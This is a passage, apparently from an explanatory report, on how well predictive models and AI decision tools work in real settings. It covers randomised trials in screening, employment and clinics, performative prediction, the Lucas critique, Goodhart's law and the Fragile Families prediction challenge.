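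This evidence is enough to justify using the policy in similar Swedish clinics, where it saves a lot of work with no sign of harm, even though nobody can explain the individual risk scores. It is much weaker evidence for using a different AI system or for screening without radiologists. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports an average AUC of about 0.89 for such systems working alone, but estimates that it could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96 in a new setting. England is now running its own trial, which is expected to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026).

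A second screening trial, ScreenTrustMRI, tested adding an MRI scan for women who had clear mammograms but high AI risk scores. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that what the researchers call "early detection failure" was less than a fifth as common among women who had the scan as among those who didn't. This is good evidence that MRI helps the women the model selects. Because all the participants had high scores, the trial doesn't show whether the model selects women better than a simpler rule would, such as offering MRI to those with dense breasts.

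### Job programmes in Switzerland

A policy can fail a trial because people don't follow it. In 2005 Behncke and colleagues tested the Swiss recommendation system in 21 employment offices, where they randomly assigned 146 caseworkers to have access to it and 137 to work without it. The system used records of 460,442 people to estimate how many months of stable employment each jobseeker would have in the next year if they started each type of programme, or none for now. In one example, the estimate was 6.7 months with no programme, 6.1 with computer training and 2.7 with a job search course. The estimates were therefore meant to rank the options by their benefit.

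The caseworkers ignored the recommendations, as they were free to do. Those with access assigned the top recommendation to 12% of their jobseekers. The researchers also calculated recommendations for the other caseworkers' jobseekers without showing them to anyone, and 12% of those jobseekers were assigned the top recommendation too. Caseworkers with access opened the predictions for only 37% of their jobseekers, and 15% of these caseworkers never opened any.

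So the trial gives no evidence on whether the recommendations were good. Behncke and colleagues suspect that caseworkers trusted their own judgement more or saw the system as a threat to their independence. Some may also have disagreed with the system's goal. In a survey, about 40% of Swiss caseworkers said their main aim for low-skilled jobseekers was to improve the client's personal situation, while the law gives priority to a quick return to work. The researchers suggest paying caseworkers to comply during a future trial. That would test the recommendations better, but it wouldn't show what would happen in offices without such payments.

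### A language model in Kenyan clinics

AI Consult, a tool based on a large language model, changed its users' decisions. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya, uses it to check clinicians' notes during a visit and warn them of possible mistakes. Penda Health and OpenAI studied 39,849 visits in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025). Physicians who reviewed the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the tool.

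NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes one such case. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. Then a warning to check his heart appeared on her screen. She listened and heard a sign of a heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. She said she would have missed it on any other day.

A randomised trial then tested whether patients got better. According to ReachMD, the trial assigned 52 clinical officers to use the tool and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the tool was safe and improved clinical decisions, but did not significantly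 change short-term patient outcomes.

One explanation is that failures were too rare for the trial to detect a modest benefit. With about 4,850 patients in each group, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 0.6 percentage points, even before allowing for the tendency of patients of the same clinician to have similar results. The data are therefore compatible with anything from about a fifth fewer failures to about two fifths more. Two weeks is also short enough that a baby sent home with an undiagnosed heart defect might well have recovered from his cold and counted as a success.

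Another explanation is that many of the errors the tool prevents would not have harmed anyone, because most people who visit a primary care clinic get better anyway. A clinic could reasonably use AI Consult to improve its notes and catch occasional serious mistakes, but it doesn't yet have good evidence that the tool will make its patients healthier on average.

### Students at risk of dropping out

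The advising programme that raised graduation at Georgia State by seven percentage points was part of a trial at 11 American universities. *MAAPS Advising Experiment* (Rossman, Kurzweil and Lewis, 2023) reports no effect across the whole trial. Of 10,037 students from poorer families or whose parents had not been to college, about 70% graduated within six years, with or without the programme. At Georgia State, 68% of the 488 students who were in the programme graduated, compared with 61% of the 476 who were not.

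A result this strong has less than a 2% chance of arising by luck at any one university, but about an 18% chance of arising at one or more of 11. Still, there are good reasons to think the effect was real. Georgia State led the project and was the only university to run the programme for six years instead of three. Almost all of the gain was among Black students, who had received more of the advising than other students. Their graduation rate was 70% in the programme and 55% outside it.

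Even so, the trial can't show that the predictions helped. Students in the programme got computerised alerts, but also help planning their degrees and an adviser who, at most of the universities, had 150 students or fewer. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, examined records of 5,269 meetings at Georgia State. They estimate that in about two thirds of the steps advisers took, the advisers plausibly used information unavailable to any algorithm, such as a student's money troubles. To measure how much the alerts helped, a university would have to choose at random which advisers received them and give every adviser the same number of students.

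Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, by contrast, gave schools risk scores and left them to decide what to do. Juan Perdomo and colleagues examined nearly a decade of its use in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023). There was no randomised trial, so they compared students whose scores fell just above and just below the cut-off for a high-risk label. Such students are nearly alike, so a clear gap in their graduation rates would suggest that the label made a difference. They found no clear gap, even though the system accurately ranked students by their risk of dropping out.

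This method measures the label's effect only near the cut-off, so students at much higher risk might have benefited more. The weak result is also hard to explain because, as Schechtman and colleagues note, there are few records of what schools did after seeing a score. Perdomo and colleagues argue that individual scores may not have been needed, because dropout risk depends so heavily on where students go to school that the state could direct help just as efficiently by choosing schools and districts.

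### Predicting the results of experiments

Trials are slow and expensive, so a model that could predict their results would be useful. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Luke Hewitt and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 measured effects. For each experiment, they had the language model GPT-4 simulate the answers of people who saw different versions of the text, and used the differences between those answers to predict the effects. The correlation with the real effects was 0.85, where 1 would be perfect. It was 0.90 for unpublished studies that could not have been in GPT-4's training data, so the model was not just repeating results it had memorised.

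In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues (2024) showed language models and neuroscientists two versions of a study's abstract, one with an altered result. The models picked the real version about 81% of the time and the neuroscientists about 63%. The models in both studies are now several generations old, and current ones may well do better.

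Hewitt and colleagues' test avoids the main weakness of the sepsis network's record. GPT-4 was predicting effects that randomised experiments had measured, so its success is evidence about what actions cause. But most of the experiments measured how people answered a survey after reading a short text. The predictions were less accurate for a set of "megastudies", which each compared many ways of changing the same attitude or behaviour. A tax office choosing among 50 reminder letters has to make the same kind of comparison.

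A rough calculation shows how much the accuracy of the predictions matters. Suppose the predicted and true effects of the letters both follow bell curves, and the office picks a letter whose predicted effect is two standard deviations above average. If the correlation between predicted and true effects is *r*, the letter's true effect will be 2*r* standard deviations above average, give or take √(1 − *r*²). With a correlation of 0.85, that is 1.7 give or take 0.5, so the letter is almost certainly better than average. With a correlation of 0.4, it is 0.8 give or take 0.9, and about one in five letters picked this way would be worse than average.

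Even the weaker forecasts would help the office decide which five letters to test. It could also send the top letter without a trial, since a poor letter would do little harm and the office could soon replace it. These forecasts would not justify adopting an expensive or irreversible policy, especially one unlike anything in the experiments used to test the model.

### Decisions that trials cannot cover

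MASAI's results on interval cancers were published almost five years after the first woman took part. Developers of language models release new versions every few months, so by the end of a trial that long, few people would still use the model it tested. Researchers can save time by measuring an earlier outcome than the one they care about, as MASAI did by measuring interval cancers instead of deaths. But the drugs for irregular heartbeats would have passed a trial that measured only heartbeats, even though they increased deaths.

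Some policies can't be tested with a comparison group. A government can test a reminder letter on a random half of taxpayers, but it can't give a random half of the country a different currency or a different central bank interest rate. For those decisions, it has to rely on theory and on past cases in other countries.

Other policies have effects that appear only when everyone is covered. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2013), by Bruno Crépon and colleagues, describes a French trial of job counselling designed to detect this. In each of 235 areas, the researchers randomly set the share of eligible young jobseekers who were offered counselling, from none to all. Counselling helped people find stable jobs, but partly at the expense of others looking for work in the same area. An ordinary trial comparing people with and without counselling would have overstated the benefit,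 because some of the gap came from losses among those without it. The Swiss trial could have had this flaw if caseworkers had followed the recommendations, since jobseekers from both groups were looking for work in the same towns.

An expanding programme can also run out of the skilled staff who made it work. Schechtman and colleagues point out that a university can extend an algorithm to any number of students, but skilled advisers have limited time. Georgia State's results came from five specially trained advisers, and a state that wanted the same for all its students would have to find hundreds more.

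## When forecasts and policies change the behaviour they were learned from

Old records show how patients, firms and voters behaved before anyone published or acted on a model's output. People who respond to a forecast can change the outcome it describes. The Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern (1928), in *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("Economic Forecasting"), argued that this makes public forecasts of the economy impossible in principle, because people react to any widely believed forecast and their reactions make it wrong. He compared the problem to Sherlock Holmes and his enemy each trying to guess what the other expects. *It Is “In Principle” Impossible to Use Economic Theory and Statistics* (2020) recounts that he also thought economic samples were too small and too varied to support statistical conclusions.

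### Forecasts that allow for their own influence

In 1954 Herbert Simon argued that election forecasters can allow for people's reactions in advance, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani argued the same for market forecasters. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) sets out their argument. If P is the published forecast of a price, and R(P) is the price that results once people have responded to the forecast, then the forecast is correct when R(P) = P. Such a value of P is called a fixed point of R.

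For example, wheat farmers plant more when they expect a high price, and the larger harvest then lowers the price. If they all believe the forecast, the price in pounds per tonne might be

R(P) = 300 − 0.5P

A forecast of 250 then leads to a price of 175, and a forecast of 100 leads to a price of 250. Both forecasts make themselves wrong, as Morgenstern expected, but a forecast of 200 leads to a price of 200 and is therefore correct.

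A correct forecast exists under much more general conditions. Suppose the price always lies between 0 and 300, and a small change in the forecast makes only a small change in the price. The price can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 300, so some forecast in that range must equal the price it produces. The 1954 papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this reasoning to many variables at once.

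The proof doesn't give the forecaster a way to find the right number. Palacio-Vera points out that this requires knowing how people will respond, including how many will believe the forecast. If half the wheat farmers ignore it and expect last year's price of 240, the correct forecast is 192, and a forecast of 200 leads to a price of 190. The forecaster could try using each year's price as the next year's forecast. Starting from 250, this gives 175, then 212.5, then 193.75, and the error halves every year. But if farmers respond three times as strongly, so that R(P) = 500 − 1.5P, the correct forecast is still 200 but the error grows by half every year.

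Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modelled a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data. This can happen even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

There can also be more than one correct forecast. Depositors who expect a bank run withdraw their money and cause one, but if they expect calm, they leave it in and the bank survives. A forecaster whom everyone trusts would be right either way, so a perfect record might reflect influence over depositors and no knowledge of banks. Palacio-Vera contrasts people who do what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, with people who do the opposite, such as drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy. In his model, if enough people do the opposite and everyone learns from past errors, a forecaster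 can make a correct public forecast without knowing how many people believe it. If nearly everyone does what they expect others to do, the forecaster mainly needs to be believed.

### Performative prediction

Machine-learning researchers call a prediction performative if publishing or using it changes the outcome it predicts. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) give the example of a bank that charges an applicant a higher interest rate because its model rates the applicant as likely to default. The higher payments can then cause the default.

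In ordinary machine learning, the cases come from a fixed distribution, and developers look for the model with the lowest average loss on it. In performative prediction, the distribution depends on the deployed model. If θ stands for the model, D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results from using it, and ℓ(*z*; θ) for its loss on a case *z*, then its performative risk is

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*z*; θ)], with *z* drawn from D(θ)

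A model is *stable* if it scores at least as well as any other model on the data that result from its own use. A model is *optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's average loss on the data that would result from using that model. If developers keep retraining a model on the latest data until it stops changing, the result is stable but may be far from optimal.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that calibrated forecasts can always be found efficiently, no matter how the forecasts influence outcomes. This improves on the 1954 results by supplying a method and by covering cases where a tiny change in the forecast has a large effect, as often happens when an organisation acts on a threshold.

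Suppose a school helps every student whose predicted chance of dropping out is 30% or more. A certain kind of student drops out 20% of the time with help and 40% of the time without it. Any forecast of 30% or more is then too high, and any lower forecast is too low. The forecaster can still be right on average by choosing at random between 30% and a number very slightly below it. Half of these students then get help, and about 30% of the whole group drop out, which matches the average forecast.

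To find such forecasts, a computer keeps a running total of its past errors, giving more weight to those made on similar cases with similar forecasts. It chooses each new forecast to make this total zero, if possible. After *n* rounds, the final model picks at random among the rules used in those rounds. The remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, about as fast as when forecasts don't influence outcomes.

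The guarantee is weaker than it may seem. In the school, the forecasts look calibrated only to someone who treats 30% and 29.99% as the same number. Separating the two groups would reveal dropout rates of 20% and 40%. The method also needs many rounds of publishing a forecast and observing the outcome. By Perdomo's cautious bound, it takes about 10,000 rounds to be 95% sure that the average forecast is within eight percentage points of the average outcome. A large school district might have that many students in a year or two. A central bank that publishes eight forecasts a year would need 1,250 years, and the public would have to respond to its forecasts in the same way throughout.

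Perdomo shows with an artificial example that even perfectly calibrated forecasts can be useless. In a concrete version, a rating agency forecasts whether new firms will survive. The firms are all alike, and lenders trust the agency so completely that a firm's chance of survival almost equals the forecast. The chance is one percentage point higher than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point lower otherwise.

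An agency that switches at random between 50% and a number just above it will see half the firms survive. Its forecasts are calibrated, but they explain none of the variation in survival, because firms that fail had practically the same forecast as those that survive. The table compares this agency with two others by the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for survival, 0 for failure).

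| Forecast for every firm | Firms that survive if the agency publishes it | Error on records from the 50% agency | Error in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 0% | 1% | 0.50 | 0.01 |

The 50% model is stable because no other forecast does better on the records it produces. But it has the highest error in use of any single forecast the agency could publish. A held-out test on those records would rank the three models in the reverse order of their accuracy in use.

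Accuracy also gives the agency no reason to prefer a forecast of 100% to a forecast of 0%, although one keeps almost every firm in business and the other ruins almost all of them. Treutlein and Hudson's *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* studies an AI forecaster in this position, rewarded for accuracy and able to influence events through its predictions. As Perdomo notes, developers can also score a model on whether the outcomes are good. The rating agency is an extreme case, because its forecasts almost completely determine the outcome. A forecast with less influence would distort the test scores less.

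### Accurate predictions that harm patients

In medicine, a forecast can influence the outcome by changing who gets treated. Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a hospital that offers radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for patients with the best predicted chance of surviving six months. Its model bases this prediction only on whether the tumour is growing fast or slowly. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

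Here is a version with invented numbers, for 100 patients of each kind:

| | Survivors, slow tumours | Survivors, fast tumours | All survivors | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital treats everyone | 60 | 40 | 100 | 0.60 |
| Hospital stops treating fast tumours | 60 | 20 | 80 | 0.71 |

When a model has only two possible forecasts, its AUC is the average of the share of survivors who were given the better forecast and the share of patients who died who were given the worse one. Before the change, these shares are 60 out of 100 survivors and 60 out of 100 deaths, so the AUC is 0.60. After the change, 20 more patients have died, yet the model ranks patients better, with shares of 60 out of 80 survivors and 80 out of 120 deaths and an AUC of 0.71.

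The AUC rises because the harm falls on patients who were already expected to do badly, which widens the gap between the groups. In the simple setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse, the AUC cannot fall if the hospital treats only patients with good prospects and the treatment harms no one.

Conversely, a useful model can look worse once people act on its predictions. Fybish and Susnjak discuss models that predict which patients will soon be back in hospital, so that staff can follow up those at high risk. If 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 20 of 100 low-risk patients would return without follow-up, the AUC is 0.62. If follow-up calls cut the high-risk figure to 20, the AUC falls to 0.50, no better than guessing. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would drop a programme that prevents 20 readmissions.

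A change in the AUC can still be informative if the hospital knows what it did before. In the simple setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues can tell benefit from harm by looking at whether the AUC rose or fell, whether the hospital used to treat everyone or no one, and whether the predicted outcome is good or bad. They criticise American and European drug regulators for planning to monitor medical AI mainly by its predictive performance, which is not enough on its own.

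Calibration would have exposed the harm in the radiotherapy example, because the model gave patients with fast tumours a 40% chance and only 20% of them survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a more general result. If a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, then its use has not changed the predicted outcome for any group. The proof is short. Calibration before use means that each group's forecast equals its old survival rate, and calibration afterwards means that the same forecast equals its new survival rate, so the two rates are equal. The change in a group's survival rate is

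(new treatment − old treatment) × (effect of treatment on survival)

where treatment is 1 if the hospital treats the group and 0 if it doesn't. For this to be zero, either the hospital treats the group as before or the treatment makes no difference to the group's survival.

The theorem assumes a model with a single yes-or-no input and a hospital that used to treat either everyone or no one. With more inputs, some patients could do better while others with the same forecast did worse, so the survival rate for that forecast might not change.

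A model that stays calibrated can still be useful for treatment decisions, although van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude otherwise. In their example, radiotherapy does not prolong the lives of patients with slow tumours. If the hospital had stopped treating those patients, their survival would not have changed and the model would have stayed calibrated, but they would have avoided the side effects.

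Running a model silently before launch cannot reveal any of these effects, because nobody acts on the output. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend choosing at random which doctors get the model, as in the Kenyan trial of AI Consult.

### The Lucas critique

A change of policy can have a similar effect on a whole economy, even if nobody publishes a forecast. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the American economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships in economic data depend on decisions people made with the existing policy in mind. If the government changes the policy, people change their decisions, and the old relationships may no longer hold. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

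His best-known example is the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Suppose the economy really works like this, with everything in percent:

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

Only unexpected inflation lowers unemployment. In Lucas's version, a business sees the price of its product rise and can't tell whether customers want more of it or all prices are going up. It takes the rise partly as a sign of higher demand and produces more. If it had expected all prices to rise that much, it would not have increased production.

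For decades the central bank has kept inflation between 0% and 4%, with an average of 2%, and everyone has come to expect 2%. Putting 2 into the equation gives

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − 2) = 6 − 0.5 × inflation

An analyst who plots the data will find exactly this line, and so will a neural network. At 6% inflation, the line gives 3% unemployment. The government therefore decides to run inflation at 6% permanently. Suppose people close half the gap between expected and actual inflation each year:

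| Year | Inflation | Expected inflation | Unemployment on the old line | Actual unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 6% | 4% | 3% | 4% |
| 3 | 6% | 5% | 3% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 6% | 5.5% | 3% | 4.75% |
| Eventually | 6% | 6% | 3% | 5% |

Inflation ends up three times as high, and unemployment is no lower. If the government then cuts inflation back to 2% while people still expect 6%, unemployment rises to 7%.

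A held-out test would not have revealed the problem. Expected inflation is 2% in every year of the data, so the old line fits the held-out years perfectly, whether the analyst holds back random years or the most recent decade. More data from the same period would only make the analyst more confident in the line.

The line fails even within the range of past inflation, which never exceeded 4%, so extrapolating to 6% was not the only problem. If the government holds inflation at 4%, a level the country has often seen, the line predicts 4% unemployment, but actual unemployment still drifts back to 5%. This happens because people come to expect the 4% inflation that used to surprise them. Expected inflation never varied in the data, so the model could not learn its effect even if it were added as an input.

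Short-term forecasts can stay accurate despite this. Lucas noticed that economic forecasters regularly corrected their models for recent errors. In the example, a forecaster who added each year's error to the next year's forecast would be wrong by one percentage point in the second year, half a point in the third and a quarter of a point in the fourth. The forecaster would soon have a good record again, but the model's estimate of permanent inflation's effect on unemployment would still be wrong. Lucas concluded that the features that make short-term forecasts succeed are "unrelated to quantitative policy evaluation".

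Understanding the model would not have prevented the mistake, since the old line has only two numbers and was already easy to understand. The government needed the kind of knowledge Cox asked for, in this case knowledge of how people form expectations.

Lucas's model also implies that erratic policy weakens producers' response to surprise inflation. If half of the unexpected variation in a baker's prices comes from demand for bread, the baker treats half of any unexpected rise as a reason to bake more. If general inflation becomes so unstable that demand for bread accounts for only a quarter of the variation, the baker responds half as strongly to the same rise.

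### Goodhart's law and gaming

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, similarly observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The growth of the money supply, for example, may be a useful sign of future spending. But if a government restricts one kind of bank deposit to control spending, banks and their customers can switch to another kind, and the official figure becomes a less useful sign of spending.

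People can also change what a model measures about them without changing what it is meant to predict. Researchers call this strategic classification, or gaming. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a patient who knows that high-risk people get extra care after leaving hospital and therefore exaggerates symptoms or a lack of support at home.

A lender's records might show that 95% of borrowers with at least £1,000 in savings repay their loans, compared with 80% of other borrowers. Of 1,000 applicants, 400 have the savings. The lender announces that it will lend only to people with £1,000 in the bank, and 300 of the other 600 borrow the money from relatives for a week. The lender accepts 700 people and expects 95% of them to repay, but only about 89% do. The old records contain no sign of this because nobody had a reason to borrow the £1,000 before the lender started checking for it.

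If savings themselves help people repay, by getting them through a bad month, then applicants who really build up savings become better borrowers, and the rule does some good. To know which response to expect, the lender has to know why savings and repayment go together, and a test of the forecast does not show that.

Opacity can help here, because applicants who don't know what a model uses have a harder time gaming it. But they can compare accepted applications with rejected ones to work out what it uses, and advisers can do this for many clients. A lender that can't tell which inputs matter most to its own model also doesn't know which ones to protect against false information. Perdomo's calibration method doesn't solve this problem, because it assumes that forecasts change outcomes but not inputs.

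### How large the shifts are in practice

These arguments show that a relationship can change, but not by how much. Lucas estimated the change for a tax credit that makes it cheaper for firms to buy equipment. If firms think the credit is temporary, they hurry to buy before it ends, but standard estimates assumed that firms expected it to last. Lucas calculated that the effect could be about 4.5 times larger if the credit is typically absent for five years and then available for one, and about seven times larger in the most extreme case. He thought that more realistic assumptions about how fast firms adjust would reduce the 4.5 somewhat. The usual method therefore underestimates the effect of this policy, although it made the policy in the inflation example look too good.

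Lucas's figures come from theory, and direct evidence is harder to find. *The Lucas Critique in Practice* (Neil Ericsson and John Irons, 1995) reviewed the papers that cited Lucas and found almost no evidence that the problem mattered in real data. *Testing for the Lucas Critique* (Jesper Lindé, 2001) argued in reply that the usual tests are too weak. Lindé simulated economies in which policy changes altered people's behaviour, and the tests often failed to detect this in samples as short as those economists have, so the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring.

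The most famous case is the 1970s, when inflation and unemployment rose together in many countries, contrary to the old Phillips curve. This fits Lucas's argument, but oil prices also rose steeply, which would push up both. Keynesian economists who looked for the changes in behaviour Lucas described doubted that these changes explained much of what had happened.

Even the direction of the influence can be uncertain. A published poll might help the leading candidate, if voters like to back a winner, or the candidate who is behind. According to *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910*, researchers still disagree about which is more usual. In a survey experiment, Besco (2016) found that Americans were less likely to support their own party's candidate if the candidate was far behind in the polls. A pollster publishing a forecast that allows for its own influence, as Simon proposed,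 would need to know the size of this effect in the coming election.

A forecast also has little influence if nobody acts on it. The Swiss caseworkers ignored their system's recommendations, and Wisconsin's high-risk labels made no clear difference to graduation. The risk of changing behaviour is greatest when many people follow the same forecast or when a policy gives them a strong reason to change their plans. A small, temporary change in interest rates may not give them such a reason. Eric Leeper and Tao Zha argued in 2003 that it may be reasonable to ignore a policy's effect on expectations if the policy departs only slightly from past practice.

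### Predicting the effects of a new policy

Lucas still thought it possible to predict the effects of policy. If a government follows a fixed rule that the public understands, people's responses to it can become predictable. He concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond must tell citizens what rule the government will follow.

One early approach was to keep an existing forecasting model and change only how it handled expectations. *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models* did this with two models of the American economy to simulate different rates of money growth. Many economists went further and built structural models, which start from assumptions about what households and firms want and derive how they would respond to each policy. Such a model can predict the effects of a policy that has never been tried, but the accuracy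 of its predictions depends on its assumptions.

McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, show that economists can sometimes do without a full structural model. They use past surprises, in which a central bank departed from its usual behaviour for reasons unrelated to the state of the economy. Two conditions must hold:

1. *Effects are linear.* A surprise twice as large has twice the effect, and a cut has the opposite effect of a rise.
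2. *Only the expected path of policy matters.* Households and firms care about what interest rates will be, now and in the future, and not about whether a rule or a one-off decision produces them.

If both hold, economists can imitate a new rule by adding up surprises. Suppose a central bank normally raises its interest rate by one point for each extra point of inflation, and wants to know what would happen after a rise in oil prices if it raised the rate by two points for each extra point instead. In this invented example, all figures are percentage points above normal, and the effects last two years.

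| | Interest rate, year 1 | Interest rate, year 2 | Inflation, year 1 | Inflation, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil shock under the old rule | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Effect of a surprise rise in year 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Effect of announcing in year 1 a rise for year 2 | 0 | 1 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Oil shock under the new rule | 2.8 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.75 |

The last row is the oil shock plus 0.8 of the surprise rise and 0.5 of the announced rise. These amounts make the interest rate exactly twice inflation in both years, as the new rule requires. Since people care only about the path of interest rates, they would behave just as if the bank had adopted the new rule.

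An older method, by Christopher Sims and Tao Zha, uses only one kind of surprise and repeats it each year. In the example, the bank would surprise everyone with an extra point in year 1 and an extra half point in year 2. This gives inflation of 1.5 in year 1, when the right answer is 1.4. This is too high because people in year 1 don't know that policy will also be tougher in year 2, so they don't adjust in advance. McKay and Wolf avoid this form of the Lucas critique by including announcements about future policy.

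To imitate any possible rule over many quarters, economists would need as many different kinds of surprise as there are quarters. For American monetary policy, McKay and Wolf used the two best-known series of surprises, one in which interest rates soon return to normal and one in which they change more gradually. They looked for the combination that came closest to each new rule after a shock that reduces investment. These two kinds of surprise were enough to closely imitate several rules, including a target for total spending in the economy and a rule that balances inflation against output, but not a rule that holds the interest rate fixed.

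Economists who use the method need reasons to believe both conditions. The condition about the path of policy fails if people treat an interest-rate decision as a clue to what the central bank knows about the economy. The effect of a rise could then depend on why people think the bank made it. The linearity condition makes the method better suited to comparing ways to steady the economy around its usual level than to evaluating a change in that level. McKay and Wolf say it is poorly suited to studying a change in the inflation target. A government that wants to move from 2% inflation to 6%, as in the Phillips curve example, would still need a theory of how expectations adjust, or evidence from countries that have tried it.

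## How well past data predict social outcomes

A forecast about people's lives can fail even when nobody reacts to it and no policy changes. In the best-known test, researchers tried to predict what had happened to families who never saw the predictions, and even the best ones were poor.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

The Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study follows children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers interviewed the families at the child's birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. They also questioned teachers, tested the children and visited their homes.

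*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest that the organisers ran with the age-15 data before releasing them. Contestants received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the child's birth to age nine, and the age-15 outcomes for half of the families. They had to predict six outcomes for the other half: the child's school grades, the child's grit (perseverance), eviction, material hardship such as going without food, whether the main caregiver was laid off, and whether the caregiver took job training. The organisers scored 160 teams on families whose outcomes no team had seen.

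The score was R², which compares a model's squared errors with those from predicting the training average for everyone:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from predicting the average)

R² is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that does no better than predicting the average. The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. With an R² of 0.2, the typical error is 11% smaller than when predicting the average, because √(1 − 0.2) is about 0.89. With an R² of 0.05, it is 2.5% smaller.

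For each outcome, the organisers also fitted a simple regression with four variables chosen by an expert: the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The best entries were only slightly better than this regression, and many were worse. Although the teams used very different methods, their predictions were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes. Nearly all the teams were accurate about the same children and inaccurate about the same others, so combining their predictions helped little.

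In an interview with Maffeo and Rudin, Salganik said it was basically impossible to understand how the winning model for grades, grit and layoffs worked. Even with the contestants' code and data, the organisers often could not reproduce their results. A government that bought such a model would take on these problems for a very small gain in accuracy.

Six outcomes is a small sample, and these might have been unusually hard to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) therefore tried to predict 484 outcomes from the same study, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. Across all the outcomes, the chosen models' median advantage over a regression on a single variable was 0.01.

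Some outcomes were much easier to predict, with an R² of 0.63 for whether the child's parents were married to each other, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. These outcomes change slowly or depend heavily on their earlier values. A regression using only a child's sex and height at nine predicted height at 15 as well as the best complex model did.

### Luck and missing information

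Princeton SPIA (2020), the university's public policy school, quotes the study's leader, Sara McLanahan, as saying that either luck matters a great deal in people's lives or social scientists' theories leave out important variables. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, looked for both by interviewing 40 of the families. They also split a model's expected squared error into two parts:

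E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

Suppose 100 children have identical records, but half have a grade point average of 2.0 and half have 4.0. Forecasting 3.0 for every child gives the lowest average squared error, which is 1. Lundberg and colleagues call this *irreducible error* because no method can lower it without better records. If a model forecasts 3.2 instead, it adds 0.04 of *learning error*, which better methods or data on more children could remove.

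The interviews suggested several sources of irreducible error. A boy whom the researchers call Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 but reported 1.75. He was attending an online school from the basement that term and often played video games instead, which a survey at age nine could not have recorded. His grades recovered after his mother moved him back upstairs.

Lola scored 3.75, higher than the predicted 3.04. An elderly neighbour had got her ready for school when her mother was in trouble, and her grandparents later took in Lola and her mother. A survey could have recorded such help, but this one did not. Hennessey said in the survey at age nine that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest possible answer. Other children who gave that answer probably had much milder problems than hers, which included physical fights and calls to the police.

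Interviews can't show how much of the total error comes from each source. An explanation is easy to find once the grades are known, and other children in Charles's position might have done well. Lundberg and colleagues reduced the risk of hindsight bias by having someone who didn't know the child's grades lead each interview. They found no short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

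Asking many more questions can lower the irreducible error but also raise the learning error. With 1,000 variables, a model with a weight for each variable and each pair of variables has 500,500 weights to estimate, and the contest had training data on 2,121 children.

### Six million Dutch residents

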